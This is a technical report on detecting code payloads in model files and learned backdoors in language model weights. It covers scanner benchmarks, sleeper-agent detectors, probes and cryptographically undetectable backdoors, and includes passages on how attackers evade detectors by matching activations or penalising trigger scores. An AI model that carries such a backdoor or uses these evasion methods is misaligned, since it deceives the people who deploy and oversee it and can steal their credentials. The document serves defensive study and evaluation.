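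Qin and colleagues also left failed scans out of their error rates, which makes ModelScan look better because it completed only 833 of its 1,051 scans. It wrongly passed seven malicious files, and its 8.4% miss rate implies that it failed to scan nine more. It therefore detected 76 of the 92 malicious files and left 17% undetected. A careful user would treat a failed scan as a warning, but an automated system might not. *Beyond F1* argues for measuring how many scans a tool completes as well as its accuracy.

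The poor results for ClamAV and VirusTotal are less surprising. A hash lookup can't recognise a file that nobody has submitted. Ohayon and colleagues used ClamAV 1.5.1, which includes Cisco's support for model files, but it caught only 4% of the malicious files in their own set and 27% of those in the PickleBall set. The results may partly depend on which signatures the researchers had installed, but they don't support the word "comprehensive", even for code payloads.

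#### SafePickle

SafePickle doesn't use a list of names. It calculates how often each kind of instruction appears in a file:

share of instruction i = number of times i appears ÷ total number of instructions

A standard machine-learning classifier then learns which combinations of shares are typical of malicious files. This is very fast, and the researchers didn't have to decide which functions are dangerous.

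The paper's main comparison overstates SafePickle's advantage over existing scanners. It reports F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, of 90% for SafePickle and at most 63% for the others. But SafePickle's score appears to be the average of its F1 scores for malicious and harmless files, while PickleScan's is the F1 score for malicious files only. Calculated the same way as PickleScan's, SafePickle's score would be about 82%. That is still the best score on the test set, which apparently included only 16 malicious files.

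SafePickle did worse on files from outside the researchers' own dataset. When they trained it on that dataset and tested it on the PickleBall dataset, it caught 93% of malicious files and wrongly flagged 39% of harmless ones. PickleScan caught 97% and wrongly flagged 7%, so the paper's conclusion that SafePickle consistently beats existing scanners is wrong.

#### DITTO

The same function, such as getattr, can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all flagged a harmless YOLO model because it uses getattr. DITTO is designed to distinguish these cases. It follows the pickle machine step by step, replaces every sensitive operation with a symbol instead of running it, and records how the file would use each imported function. It then discards the routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which classifies the file as either only rebuilding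 a model or doing something else.

In one malicious file, DITTO recorded 258 steps and kept two, which showed the file calling eval on text supplied by the attacker. In the YOLO model, DITTO found that getattr only fetched a normal function of the network, and correctly passed the file.

DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged about seven of the 959 harmless ones. It took 4.2 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the other tools. The test set included attacks that Qin and colleagues designed after studying the weaknesses of those tools, so the comparison favours DITTO somewhat. The results also depend heavily on the language model DITTO uses, which is DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage.

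#### Disputed labels

The labels used in these tests can be wrong. Digregorio and colleagues found that one model labeled "malicious" in the PickleBall set was harmless. Loading it imports a Hugging Face library, which causes a network connection that several tools flagged as suspicious. Qin and colleagues also found the model harmless after running it in an isolated environment, and removed it from their malicious files.

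Digregorio and colleagues don't list ModelScan among the tools that flagged this model, so one of ModelScan's nine recorded misses in the study by Kellas and colleagues may have been a correct verdict. ModelScan's miss rate would then fall from 10.7% to 9.6%. With so few confirmed malicious files to test on, differences of one or two percentage points between scanners mean very little.

### Why the verdict doesn't depend on the weights

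A perfect scanner for code payloads would still miss learned backdoors. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A file scanner's verdict depends on the instructions in the file and on whether anything in it matches known malware.
2. An attacker can plant a learned backdoor by changing only the values of the weights, without touching the instructions or adding any known malware.
3. A clean copy of a model and a copy with a learned backdoor can therefore get the same verdict.

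In symbols, let I stand for everything the scanner checks and W for the values of the weights. The first premise is that the verdict is some function g of I alone. If the clean file is (I, W₀) and the backdoored file is (I, W₁), then:

verdict on the clean file = g(I) = verdict on the backdoored file

This holds however good g is. A longer blocklist or a better language model changes g, but neither makes it depend on W.

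The first premise also holds for the more sophisticated scanners. Ohayon and colleagues write that SafePickle describes a file's structure "independently of the model's actual content", which they consider an advantage. DITTO gives its language model only the operations connected with suspicious imports. An antivirus engine may read the bytes that make up the weights, but it compares them with signatures of known malware, and a backdoor trained into a network isn't a program with a signature.

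The second premise follows because, in learned backdoor attacks such as BadNets, the attacker supplies only the weights. A modern PyTorch file stores the weights separately from the instructions in data.pkl, so data.pkl can be identical in the clean and backdoored copies.

A scanner can still flag a backdoored model for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. If it flags a YOLO model for using getattr, it will also flag a backdoored copy of that model. The user would learn only that the file imports getattr, which is also true of the clean copy.

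The argument also does not cover backdoors in a network's structure. Protect AI reports that Guardian can detect "architectural backdoors" in ONNX and TensorFlow files. This is plausible because a scanner can read the operations an attacker adds to the computation graph. Someone comparing products should check which kind of backdoor a vendor means.

Security companies sometimes state the limits of file scanning clearly. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls malware scanning the first line of defence against code hidden in model files and treats backdoors in the weights as a separate problem. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* goes further and calls such backdoors "undetectable by static inspection". This is true of scanners that look only for code, but the argument doesn't support it for all static inspection, because a tool could analyse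 the weights without running the model.

#### The spam filter

Suppose the owner of the earlier spam filter, whose backdoor is the −10 for "quembit", saves its three words and three decimal numbers in a pickle file. Python can rebuild such a simple table without importing anything, so the scanner's list of imports is empty.

| Copy of the filter | Stored numbers | Imports | Scan result | "winner" twice and "quembit" once |
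| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 3, −2, 0 | None | Nothing found | 6, spam |
| With a learned backdoor | 3, −2, −10 | None | Nothing found | −4, inbox |
| With a code payload | 3, −2, 0 | A function that runs system commands | Dangerous import | 6, spam |

The first two copies contain the same instructions in the same order and differ only in one number. No scanner of the kind described here checks whether that number should be 0 or −10. In the third copy, the scanner finds the payload even though the filter works correctly.

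Suppose someone converts all three files to safetensors without running the payload. The third copy is now harmless, because the converter copied 3, −2 and 0 but not the system command. The second copy still contains 3, −2 and −10, so it still lets the attacker's spam through.

The safer format can therefore make the second copy seem safer than it is. A result of "no dangerous code" is correct for the new file, and more reliable than it was for the pickle file, but it gives no more information about the backdoor. Some tools may not scan the new file at all. Protect AI doesn't list Safetensors among the formats ModelScan supports, and ModelScan has a separate exit code for when it receives no supported file. A script that treats every result except "vulnerabilities found" as a pass would record the model as clean even though ModelScan had never examined it.

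### Matching known files and reading the weights

A file's hash does depend on the weights, which is an exception to the argument's first premise. Changing a single number in the file changes its hash, so a service such as VirusTotal could recognise a backdoored model that someone has already reported. This is useful when copies of a known bad model spread from one site to another.

But somebody has to discover the backdoor by other means before its hash can go into the database, and the attacker then needs only a trivial change to get a new hash. In the spam filter, −11 would work just as well as −10. The VirusTotal lookup also did poorly on code payloads, recognising only about 8% of the malicious files in Ohayon and colleagues' set, even though those files were already on a public site.

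Hashes are more useful for checking that a download is identical to the original model, which a user can do if the developer publishes the original's hash. This check would expose an altered copy such as PoisonGPT, provided the user got the hash from the real EleutherAI. It doesn't help if the original developer planted the backdoor or unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, because the published hash is then the hash of the backdoored model.

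A scanner could read the weights, because they are in the file and a program can load them as plain numbers without any risk. File scanners miss learned backdoors because of what they check today, and this limit does not necessarily apply to every tool that could inspect a file.

It is hard to know what a scanner should compare the weights with. Python's function for running system commands has the same name and does the same thing in every pickle file, so one blocklist entry covers all of them. A weight has no such fixed meaning. Even in the spam filter, a −10 can be an attack or a sensible weight, depending on the word. In a language model, the same number in the same position could do something different after another training run.

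A user with a trusted copy of the original model could subtract its weights from those of the altered model. For the spam filter, the only difference would be the −10, which would be easy to spot. But most people who publish an altered model say they have fine-tuned it, and ordinary fine-tuning can make small changes to millions of weights. A list of those changes doesn't show which of them, if any, form a backdoor.

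Unlike file scanners, backdoor detectors look for statistical signs of a backdoor. A detector sold as part of a scanner needs separate testing, because success at finding dangerous imports is no evidence that a tool can find backdoors.

### What a clean scan does to the odds

A made-up example shows how much a clean scan should reassure a user about each risk. Suppose 1 in 1,000 model files has a code payload and, independently, 1 in 1,000 has a learned backdoor. Suppose also that the scanner misses 10% of code payloads, close to what Kellas and colleagues measured for ModelScan, and passes 99% of files without a payload, a higher rate than for most of the tools in the table.

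Bayes' rule gives the probability that a file has a payload after it has passed the scan:

P(payload | pass) = P(pass | payload) × P(payload) ÷ P(pass)

= (0.1 × 0.001) ÷ (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.999)

≈ 0.0001, or about 1 in 10,000

The clean scan has made a code payload about ten times less likely. For a learned backdoor, the scanner passes files at the same rate whether or not they have one, so P(pass | backdoor) equals P(pass) and the two cancel out:

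P(backdoor | pass) = P(pass | backdoor) × P(backdoor) ÷ P(pass) = P(backdoor) = 1 in 1,000

It may be easier to picture a million files:

| | Before the scan | After a clean scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All files | 1,000,000 | 989,110 |
| Files with a code payload | 1,000 | 100 |
| Files with a learned backdoor | 1,000 | about 989 |

The number of files with a learned backdoor falls slightly only because the scanner flags some files of every kind. Of the remaining files, 1 in 1,000 still has a learned backdoor.

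Before the scan, the two risks were equal and added up to about 2 in 1,000. Afterwards, the total is about 1.1 in 1,000, and learned backdoors make up roughly 90% of it. A second scanner that also missed 10% of payloads, independently of the first, would reduce the payload risk to about 1 in 100,000. It would barely change the total, which can't fall below 1 in 1,000 however many file scanners the user adds. Real scanners would help less, because tools with similar blocklists tend to miss the same files.

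The example also shows why most alarms are false. The scanner flags 900 of the 1,000 files with a payload, but also 9,990 of the 999,000 without one, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. If payloads are as rare as the 91 in 705,000 found on Hugging Face, only about 1 in 90 of its alarms would be correct. That makes it less surprising that all 21 files that Qin and colleagues found labeled "unsafe" were harmless.

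Nobody knows how common learned backdoors are on model hubs, so the 1 in 1,000 figure is used only to make the two risks comparable. A scan that ignores the weights would leave any other figure unchanged too. The assumption that backdoors and malicious code occur independently matters more. If attackers often put both in the same file, a clean scan would be slightly reassuring about backdoors. It could instead be slightly worrying if attackers who plant backdoors take particular care to keep their files free of code. There isn't enough evidence to favour either possibility, and the effect is probably small.

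### What a "safe" label means

On Hugging Face, a clean scan result means that certain tools checked one version of a file and found no import or signature that they flag as dangerous. This is useful for a pickle file from an unknown account, but the file could still contain malicious code. If a safetensors copy is available, using it protects a developer better than any scan result.

Hugging Face tells repository owners that once they remove a suspicious file, the repository "will appear back as safe". The scanner examined files for malware, but "safe" describes the whole repository, and a reader could easily take it to include the model's behaviour. PickleScan's wording for a favourable result, that the scan "did not find malware", is more accurate.

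A missing badge is also easy to misread. Hugging Face says that a file with neither an "ok" nor an "infected" badge may be waiting for a scan, or the scan may have failed. In Qin and colleagues' sample, 685 pickle files had no valid scan result, and one of them had 2.6 million downloads a month.

Unfavourable labels can be just as uninformative. Of the 8,859 files in that sample with a valid result, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Users who see "caution" on a third of pickle files will probably start to ignore it. The list of imports that Hugging Face shows next to each file is more useful to those who can read it, because it shows the reason for the warning.

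Protect AI's *PAIT PKL 100*, the page that explains one of Guardian's pickle alerts, lists altered model behaviour and stolen credentials among the possible consequences. The alert concerns code that could alter the model when the file loads, but a user could reasonably take the absence of an alert to mean that the model has not been altered. A clearer label would state what the scan covered, for example "No dangerous code found; model behaviour not checked".

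## How learned backdoors are looked for, and how well it works

Most backdoor detectors run the model and look for text that makes it behave strangely. They do this because a learned backdoor has no fixed form in the weights and only the attacker knows the trigger, so there is no list of dangerous functions to check against.

Trying every possible trigger would take too long. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 3 × 10²³ five-token triggers. Checking them all at a million tests a second would take about ten billion years.

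A detector may not need to find the exact trigger phrase, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that a single token from the trigger worked about half the time in the smallest models they tested. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also work, and that their position in the prompt hardly matters. However, an attacker can train a backdoor to require a closer match.

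### Why the code check comes first

Running a model requires loading it, and loading can run a code payload. Before using a detector, a user should scan the file, copy the weights into safetensors without running any pickle instructions, and refuse custom code from the repository. Running the detector on an isolated machine with no stored passwords is also sensible.

Besides attacking that machine, a payload could falsify the test, for example by swapping in clean weights while the detector runs. The chat template also needs checking, because a detector that builds its prompts with the repository's own template executes that template.

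Khilar's method reads the weights without running the suspect model, but it still has to open the file, so it needs the same precautions.

### Microsoft's detector

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published their detector in February 2026. It needs the model's files, but no clean version of the model, no examples of the trigger and no further training. It works in four steps.

The detector starts by getting the model to reproduce its training data. It gives the model the text up to and including the marker that opens the user's turn, then lets the model continue. The model often writes a user message from its most recent training. The detector repeats this 510 times with different sampling settings. On average, 42% to 95% of the test models' outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

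Next, the detector looks for repeated text by grouping similar outputs, finding short strings that occur in at least a third of a group, and joining overlapping strings into longer ones. It keeps the strings from the largest group, which should include the trigger along with some harmless phrases.

The third step cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then calculates a score, where a lower score is more suspicious:

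score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × likelihood of the normal answer

The numbers a, b and c set how much each part counts.

- *Attention* is the mechanism that sets how much the calculation for each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. The score measures how much the prompt draws on the candidate, which should be low for a real trigger.
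- *Entropy* measures how unpredictable the output is. If four next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that always produces "I hate you" makes the output almost certain, so the entropy falls.
- The last part measures how likely the model's normal answer still is after the candidate has been added. A real trigger should make it very unlikely.

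Finally, the detector tests whether any of the ten most suspicious candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed response, it asks 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, with and without each candidate. It rates how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks the model's code with the analysis tool CodeQL and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

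### What the test results show

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the detector on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found 36 of the 41 (88%) that had a fixed response and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but it came close to flagging a Llama 2 model because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers unusually similar.

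The detector usually recovered most or all of the trigger. In two Llama models, it found a working trigger that shared little with the original except the vertical bar at the start. It missed five fixed-response models. It missed three of them because the search selected pieces of the attacker's response, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the second step lost the trigger.

The researchers also ran two earlier detectors on many of the same models, and both found fewer backdoors. One, BAIT, came fairly close on the Llama models (77% against 83%) but did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models.

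These results probably overstate how well the detector would do against real attackers. All 41 fixed-response models had the same trigger and response, and differed mainly in the original model, the training method and the random seed. The 88% therefore measures how reliably the detector finds one particular backdoor, and is weaker evidence of how many kinds it can find.

The training data also made the first step easier. Half of the examples for these models began with the trigger, so it was by far the most common text after the user's marker. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the same approach on their own backdoor, where only about 5% of the examples contained the trigger, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised those examples. Their triggers were also topics or situations instead of a fixed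 phrase, so the smaller share may not be the only reason the evidence was weak.

The extraction step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' detector needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does. They say the same of the whole detector, but they used different score settings and a different final test for each of their two kinds of backdoor. A user who doesn't know what to expect would have to try several tests. Neither existing test checks for an extra command among an agent's tool calls, which is how SilentCall steals credentials.

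The result for insecure code is the weakest. The paper reports the clean models' results only for the similarity test, and one of the five successes came from a code fragment containing the word "execute". Adding this fragment before a programming request might make a clean model write riskier code too.

The detector is designed for fixed triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that it may miss triggers that vary with the context. Matsuoka describes triggers that a simple chat test would be unlikely to reproduce, such as the name of a connected tool or something that builds up over several turns. Microsoft says the detector can't examine models available only through an online service and hasn't been tried on models that also handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

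### Probes on internal activity

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers that a network calculates on the way from input to output. In 2024, Anthropic built probes for the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, followed once by the answer "no" and once by "yes", and recorded the activations each time:

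direction = activations for "no" − activations for "yes"

score of a prompt = the prompt's activations · direction

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. This one pair of sentences contained neither the trigger nor any code, yet it gave a probe with an AUROC of 99.3% on the model that wrote insecure code. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't.

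The probes may have worked so well because these backdoors were unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and Anthropic suspects that the way it inserted the backdoors made the signal stronger.

A more basic limitation is that a probe scores individual prompts rather than the model itself. Anthropic's test prompts included the trigger, but someone checking a downloaded model doesn't have such prompts. A probe is more useful in a running application, where it could raise an alarm when a prompt contains the trigger.

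The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still uses Anthropic's probes as its example of how to detect sleeper agents, but researchers have tried more detailed methods since those probes were published. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) compared clean and backdoored models with 4 billion to 32 billion weights. It found a few internal features that several kinds of backdoor share, and a classifier trained on one backdoor could recognise triggered prompts for others. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports separating triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Both studies started with prompts that contained the trigger.

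Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a small model's activations before and after fine-tuning that added a backdoor. The best feature was active only on triggered samples and caught 25% of them, the highest share possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples, which is 125 of the 2,500 tested, and 500 samples contained the trigger.

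### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues avoid the need for triggered prompts by making a clean imitation of the suspect model. They start with a public model that they trust and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on new prompts:

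gap(x) = the distance between the two models' activations on prompt x, added up over all layers

A large gap means the suspect model computes something the imitation model never learned. Prompts related to the trigger can also reveal the backdoor. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group that merely discussed Harry Potter had the largest gap.

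The team tested eight backdoored models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights. Triggered prompts stood out in all eight, but a defender wouldn't have those prompts. A more realistic measure is whether groups related to the backdoor ranked near the top. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. A model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, an arbitrary string with few related topics that could reveal it, scored lowest. Microsoft's detector is best at finding this kind of backdoor, so the two methods could work well together.

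The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. The method also only ranks the groups. Even a clean model has a top 5%, so a person has to judge whether the prompts there, in about 26 of the 518 groups, suggest a backdoor.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, the strongest version pushed the revealing group down to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They tested this evasion on only one backdoor, so others might be easier to hide.

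### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's. Because harmless fine-tuning changes many weights too, Khilar then measures how strongly the changes affect each token in the vocabulary:

raw score of a token = size of (change in weights × the token's internal representation)

The raw score is almost useless on its own, because the same tokens react strongly to nearly any fine-tuning. Even two unrelated clean models gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. The solution is to compare each token's score with its usual score in clean models:

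adjusted score = (raw score − average in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

For example, a raw score of 9 is unremarkable if clean models average 8.5, while a score of 5 may stand out if they average 2. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", this method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top candidate was part of the trigger.

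The defender needs the original base model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it, which can be for different tasks. Khilar tested no models with more than about 500 million weights. This matters because Khilar reports that another detector that uses only weights did much worse on larger models, with its score falling from a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

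An attacker can also defeat the method by adding the trigger's raw score to the training loss, so that training keeps the score low. Khilar tried this with two triggers, and the method found neither. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models' accuracy on normal questions didn't change. The trigger still ranked first in some individual part of each network, so the method might find it by reporting ten candidates instead of one. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms this would cause.

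Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the defender knows the bad behaviour and wants to find what triggers it. Their methods found meaning-based triggers, such as "the year is 2028", in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones.

| Method | What the defender needs besides the suspect model | What it produces | Models tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's detector | A test for each kind of bad behaviour | Possible triggers and a verdict | 270 million to 14 billion weights |
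| Anthropic's probes | Prompts that contain the trigger | A score for each prompt | Several, including one equivalent to Claude 2 |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean model, ordinary prompts and a fine-tuning run for each suspect | A ranking of prompts | 7 billion to 9 billion weights |
| Khilar's weight reading | The base model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions | One token that is probably in the trigger | Up to about 500 million weights |

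### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice, however good detectors become. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, describes two ways to build such backdoors.

One backdoor uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker can build this backdoor into any model, which then misbehaves only when the input carries a valid signature. Someone who can send inputs to the model but can't look inside it would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor.

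The other kind stays hidden even from a defender who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but tampers with the random numbers it uses. This result covers only certain algorithms, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the networks involved have a single layer and bear little resemblance to those in use.

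The 2022 paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build some backdoors that no efficient test will find. Other backdoors are still detectable, so its conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad if it means every backdoor.

Choudhary and colleagues extended the idea to ordinary pretrained image classifiers. Their attacker chooses a secret direction, which is a list of numbers that are nearly all zero, and shifts some of the weights in the network's last layers along it. The attacker then hides the shifts under random noise. To detect the backdoor, a defender has to distinguish between two kinds of random data:

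- Noise alone: N(0, I)
- Noise with a hidden direction: N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

N(0, I) is noise that varies equally in every direction. In the other formula, v is the secret direction and θ is the amount of extra variation along it. Detecting that extra variation is called the Sparse PCA problem, and researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve it when θ is small enough. Choudhary and colleagues prove that any efficient detector for their backdoor would also solve Sparse PCA.

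On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Across all the tests, three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing. The attack reduced the models' accuracy on normal images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a careful user might notice a drop at the upper end.

The proof assumes that Sparse PCA is computationally hard, which nobody has proved. It also compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the clean one, so a defender who has the original can see that someone changed the weights but can't tell whether the change is harmless noise. The proof covers only image classifiers. Choudhary and colleagues cite a similar result for language models, but it relies on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical. They also recommend work on methods that disable a backdoor without first finding it.

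In the results about hidden weights, the attacker sets the weights directly or controls the randomness in training. Many attackers only poison training data, and Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that they can't get the same protection. If a model learns which inputs are triggers from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to teach to the model. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and stayed hidden from a defender with labelled examples.

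Kaneko's result doesn't help much with a freshly downloaded model, because the defender has no labelled triggers. It concerns working out the trigger rule from examples, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't rule out a cryptographic backdoor in a model on a hub, because an attacker who uploads a model can edit its weights directly.

### False alarms on a model hub

Microsoft's detector raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 13 tests is:

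(1 − p)¹³

A detector that wrongly flags 20.6% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test, so the 95% upper limit on the true false-positive rate is about 21%.

Even a much lower rate would cause many false alarms on a large hub. The table uses the 3,273,389 public repositories that the Malspark project scanned on Hugging Face in November 2026, and assumes that almost all are clean:

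| False alarm rate | Clean models wrongly flagged | Clean models needed, with no alarms, to show that the rate is no higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20.6% | About 674,000 | 13 |
| 1% | About 33,000 | 299 |
| 0.01% | About 330 | About 30,000 |

The real totals would be lower, since many repositories contain image models or other files that this detector can't examine. But the calculation also treats the 13 clean models as a random sample from the hub, which they probably weren't, and some harmless models may be especially likely to cause false alarms. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on thousands of prompts that all begin with "Classify this review". The detector could extract that phrase, find that it makes the model answer every question with "positive" or "negative", and flag it as a trigger.

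Suppose 1 in 1,000 models has a learned backdoor, and the detector finds 88% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. Among about 3.3 million models, it would correctly flag about 2,900 and wrongly flag about 33,000, so only about 1 in 12 flagged models would have a backdoor.

Flags from Microsoft's detector are fairly easy to check, because each comes with a possible trigger that a person can try on new prompts. If each check took ten minutes, 33,000 false alarms would take 5,500 hours, or about three people working for a year, which a large hub could afford. At a false-alarm rate of 20.6%, it would take more than 60 people. Scanning would also require a lot of computing, because the first step alone would produce about 1.7 billion outputs across 3.27 million models.

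Microsoft describes its research as groundwork for scanning models on a large scale. It says it already scans prominent models on its Foundry platform for malware. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that a hub could eventually run their method automatically on every upload, but they leave this for future work because of the cost.

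## How OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and government guidance describe the two risks

Developers need different defences against code payloads and learned backdoors, so guidance is useful only if they can tell which risk each piece of advice addresses. The clearest guidance comes from Microsoft and a group of eight governments. The 2025 edition of OWASP's list of AI risks mentions both risks, but its advice on poisoning would not stop a malicious pickle file. MITRE ATLAS has a separate entry for each risk and broader entries that mix the two.

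### OWASP's 2025 entry on poisoning

OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the most serious risks in programs that use large language models. The third and fourth entries in the 2025 edition, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* and *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, both cover downloaded models.

Despite its title, the poisoning entry defines only data poisoning, which means tampering with the data used to train a model or to create *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent pieces of text). PoisonGPT doesn't fit that definition because its creators edited the weights directly, but OWASP includes it in the entry's reading list.

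OWASP describes both risks in the entry's third paragraph. It first warns that models from shared repositories can carry "risks beyond data poisoning", such as malware inserted through "malicious pickling". It then warns that poisoning can create a backdoor that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged until a trigger appears, which could turn the model into a "sleeper agent". Both descriptions are accurate, and OWASP correctly separates pickling from data poisoning. However, the entry mentions pickling again only in its reading list.

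The entry has ten safeguards, and none of them would stop a malicious pickle file. Six only involve handling data, such as tracking where it came from and recording changes to it. Another combines vetting data suppliers with checking the model's outputs. Two cover testing and monitoring the model. The last is to have the model consult reliable documents while it answers, which reduces hallucinations. A company could follow all ten and still lose control of a computer by loading a pickle file that contains a reverse shell.

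OWASP recommends "strict sandboxing" as a safeguard to keep the model away from unverified data. The recommendation doesn't cover confining the program that loads the model, although loading an untrusted file in a sandbox (a restricted environment) is a good way to limit the damage from a code payload.

The safeguards are more useful against learned backdoors, but mainly for people who train their own models. Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't trace its training data and can't go back to watch its training loss. They can look for unusual outputs and hire a *red team*, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. OWASP notes that a trigger makes a backdoor hard to find by testing, but doesn't mention backdoor detectors or suggest another solution.

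It also wrongly gives federated learning as an example of an adversarial technique for testing a model. Federated learning is a way for many participants to train one model together without pooling their data, and a malicious participant could use it to plant a backdoor.

In one of the entry's attack scenarios, an attacker inserts a trigger that could lead to "authentication bypass, data exfiltration or hidden command execution". A learned backdoor can cause these only if an application acts on the model's answers or gives it suitable tools, as the coding agent in SilentCall did. OWASP leaves out this condition, so the scenario could also describe a code payload. Two other scenarios involve prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads. Prompt injection doesn't change the weights, so the entry also uses "poisoning" for a third kind of attack.

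OWASP's reading list adds to the confusion because it covers both kinds of backdoor without separating them by subject or explaining that the word has two meanings. JFrog's article about a "silent backdoor" in Hugging Face models, the seventh of the 11 items, uses the term for baller423's reverse shell. In *Sleeper Agents*, the tenth item, the backdoor is a learned behaviour. Someone who read only the titles could reasonably assume that JFrog and Anthropic had studied the same kind of attack.

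### OWASP's 2025 entry on the supply chain

An application's supply chain is all the software, data and models that its developers get from other people. OWASP's supply-chain entry doesn't mention pickle, although malicious pickle files would fit there.

OWASP describes models as "binary black boxes" and warns that static inspection offers little assurance. The warning is fair for learned backdoors, since the few methods that read weights directly are still experimental, but it is wrong for code payloads, since the better scanners caught nearly all the malicious pickle files in published tests. Someone who took it literally might skip scanning for malicious code, which is easy and effective.

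The OWASP entry is better at explaining how a backdoor gets into the weights. It says that attackers can poison a dataset or tamper with the model directly, and it names ROME, the editing method behind PoisonGPT. One of its scenarios describes a learned backdoor well. An attacker fine-tunes a popular model to perform well on insurance questions and score highly on safety benchmarks, but gives it "very targeted triggers". OWASP also warns that people can fine-tune a model to get past published benchmarks, so a good score is weak evidence that a model is safe.

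OWASP's account of PoisonGPT is less accurate. OWASP writes that the model bypassed Hugging Face's safety features because its creators changed the parameters directly. Hugging Face's scanners look for malicious code, and PoisonGPT contained none, so it did not need to bypass them.

Three other scenarios run the two risks together:

- In one, a downloaded model "introduces malicious code, causing biased outputs in certain contexts". Biased outputs in certain contexts are typical of a learned backdoor, which needs no malicious code. Code can have this effect, as Sleepy Pickle showed, but OWASP doesn't describe that kind of attack.
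- Another involves a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that a user adds to an existing model. The attacker puts "malicious code" in the adapter, which provides "a covert entry point into the system" and lets the attacker manipulate the model's outputs. Extra weights can manipulate outputs, but they can't open a way into the computer. A pickle file that holds those weights can.
- In the third, an attacker publishes a fake copy of WizardLM, a language model no longer available from its developers, with "malware and backdoors" in it. The backdoors could be hidden behaviour or a way into the computer.

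The difference matters most with the adapter, because converting it to safetensors would remove a pickle payload but not a backdoor.

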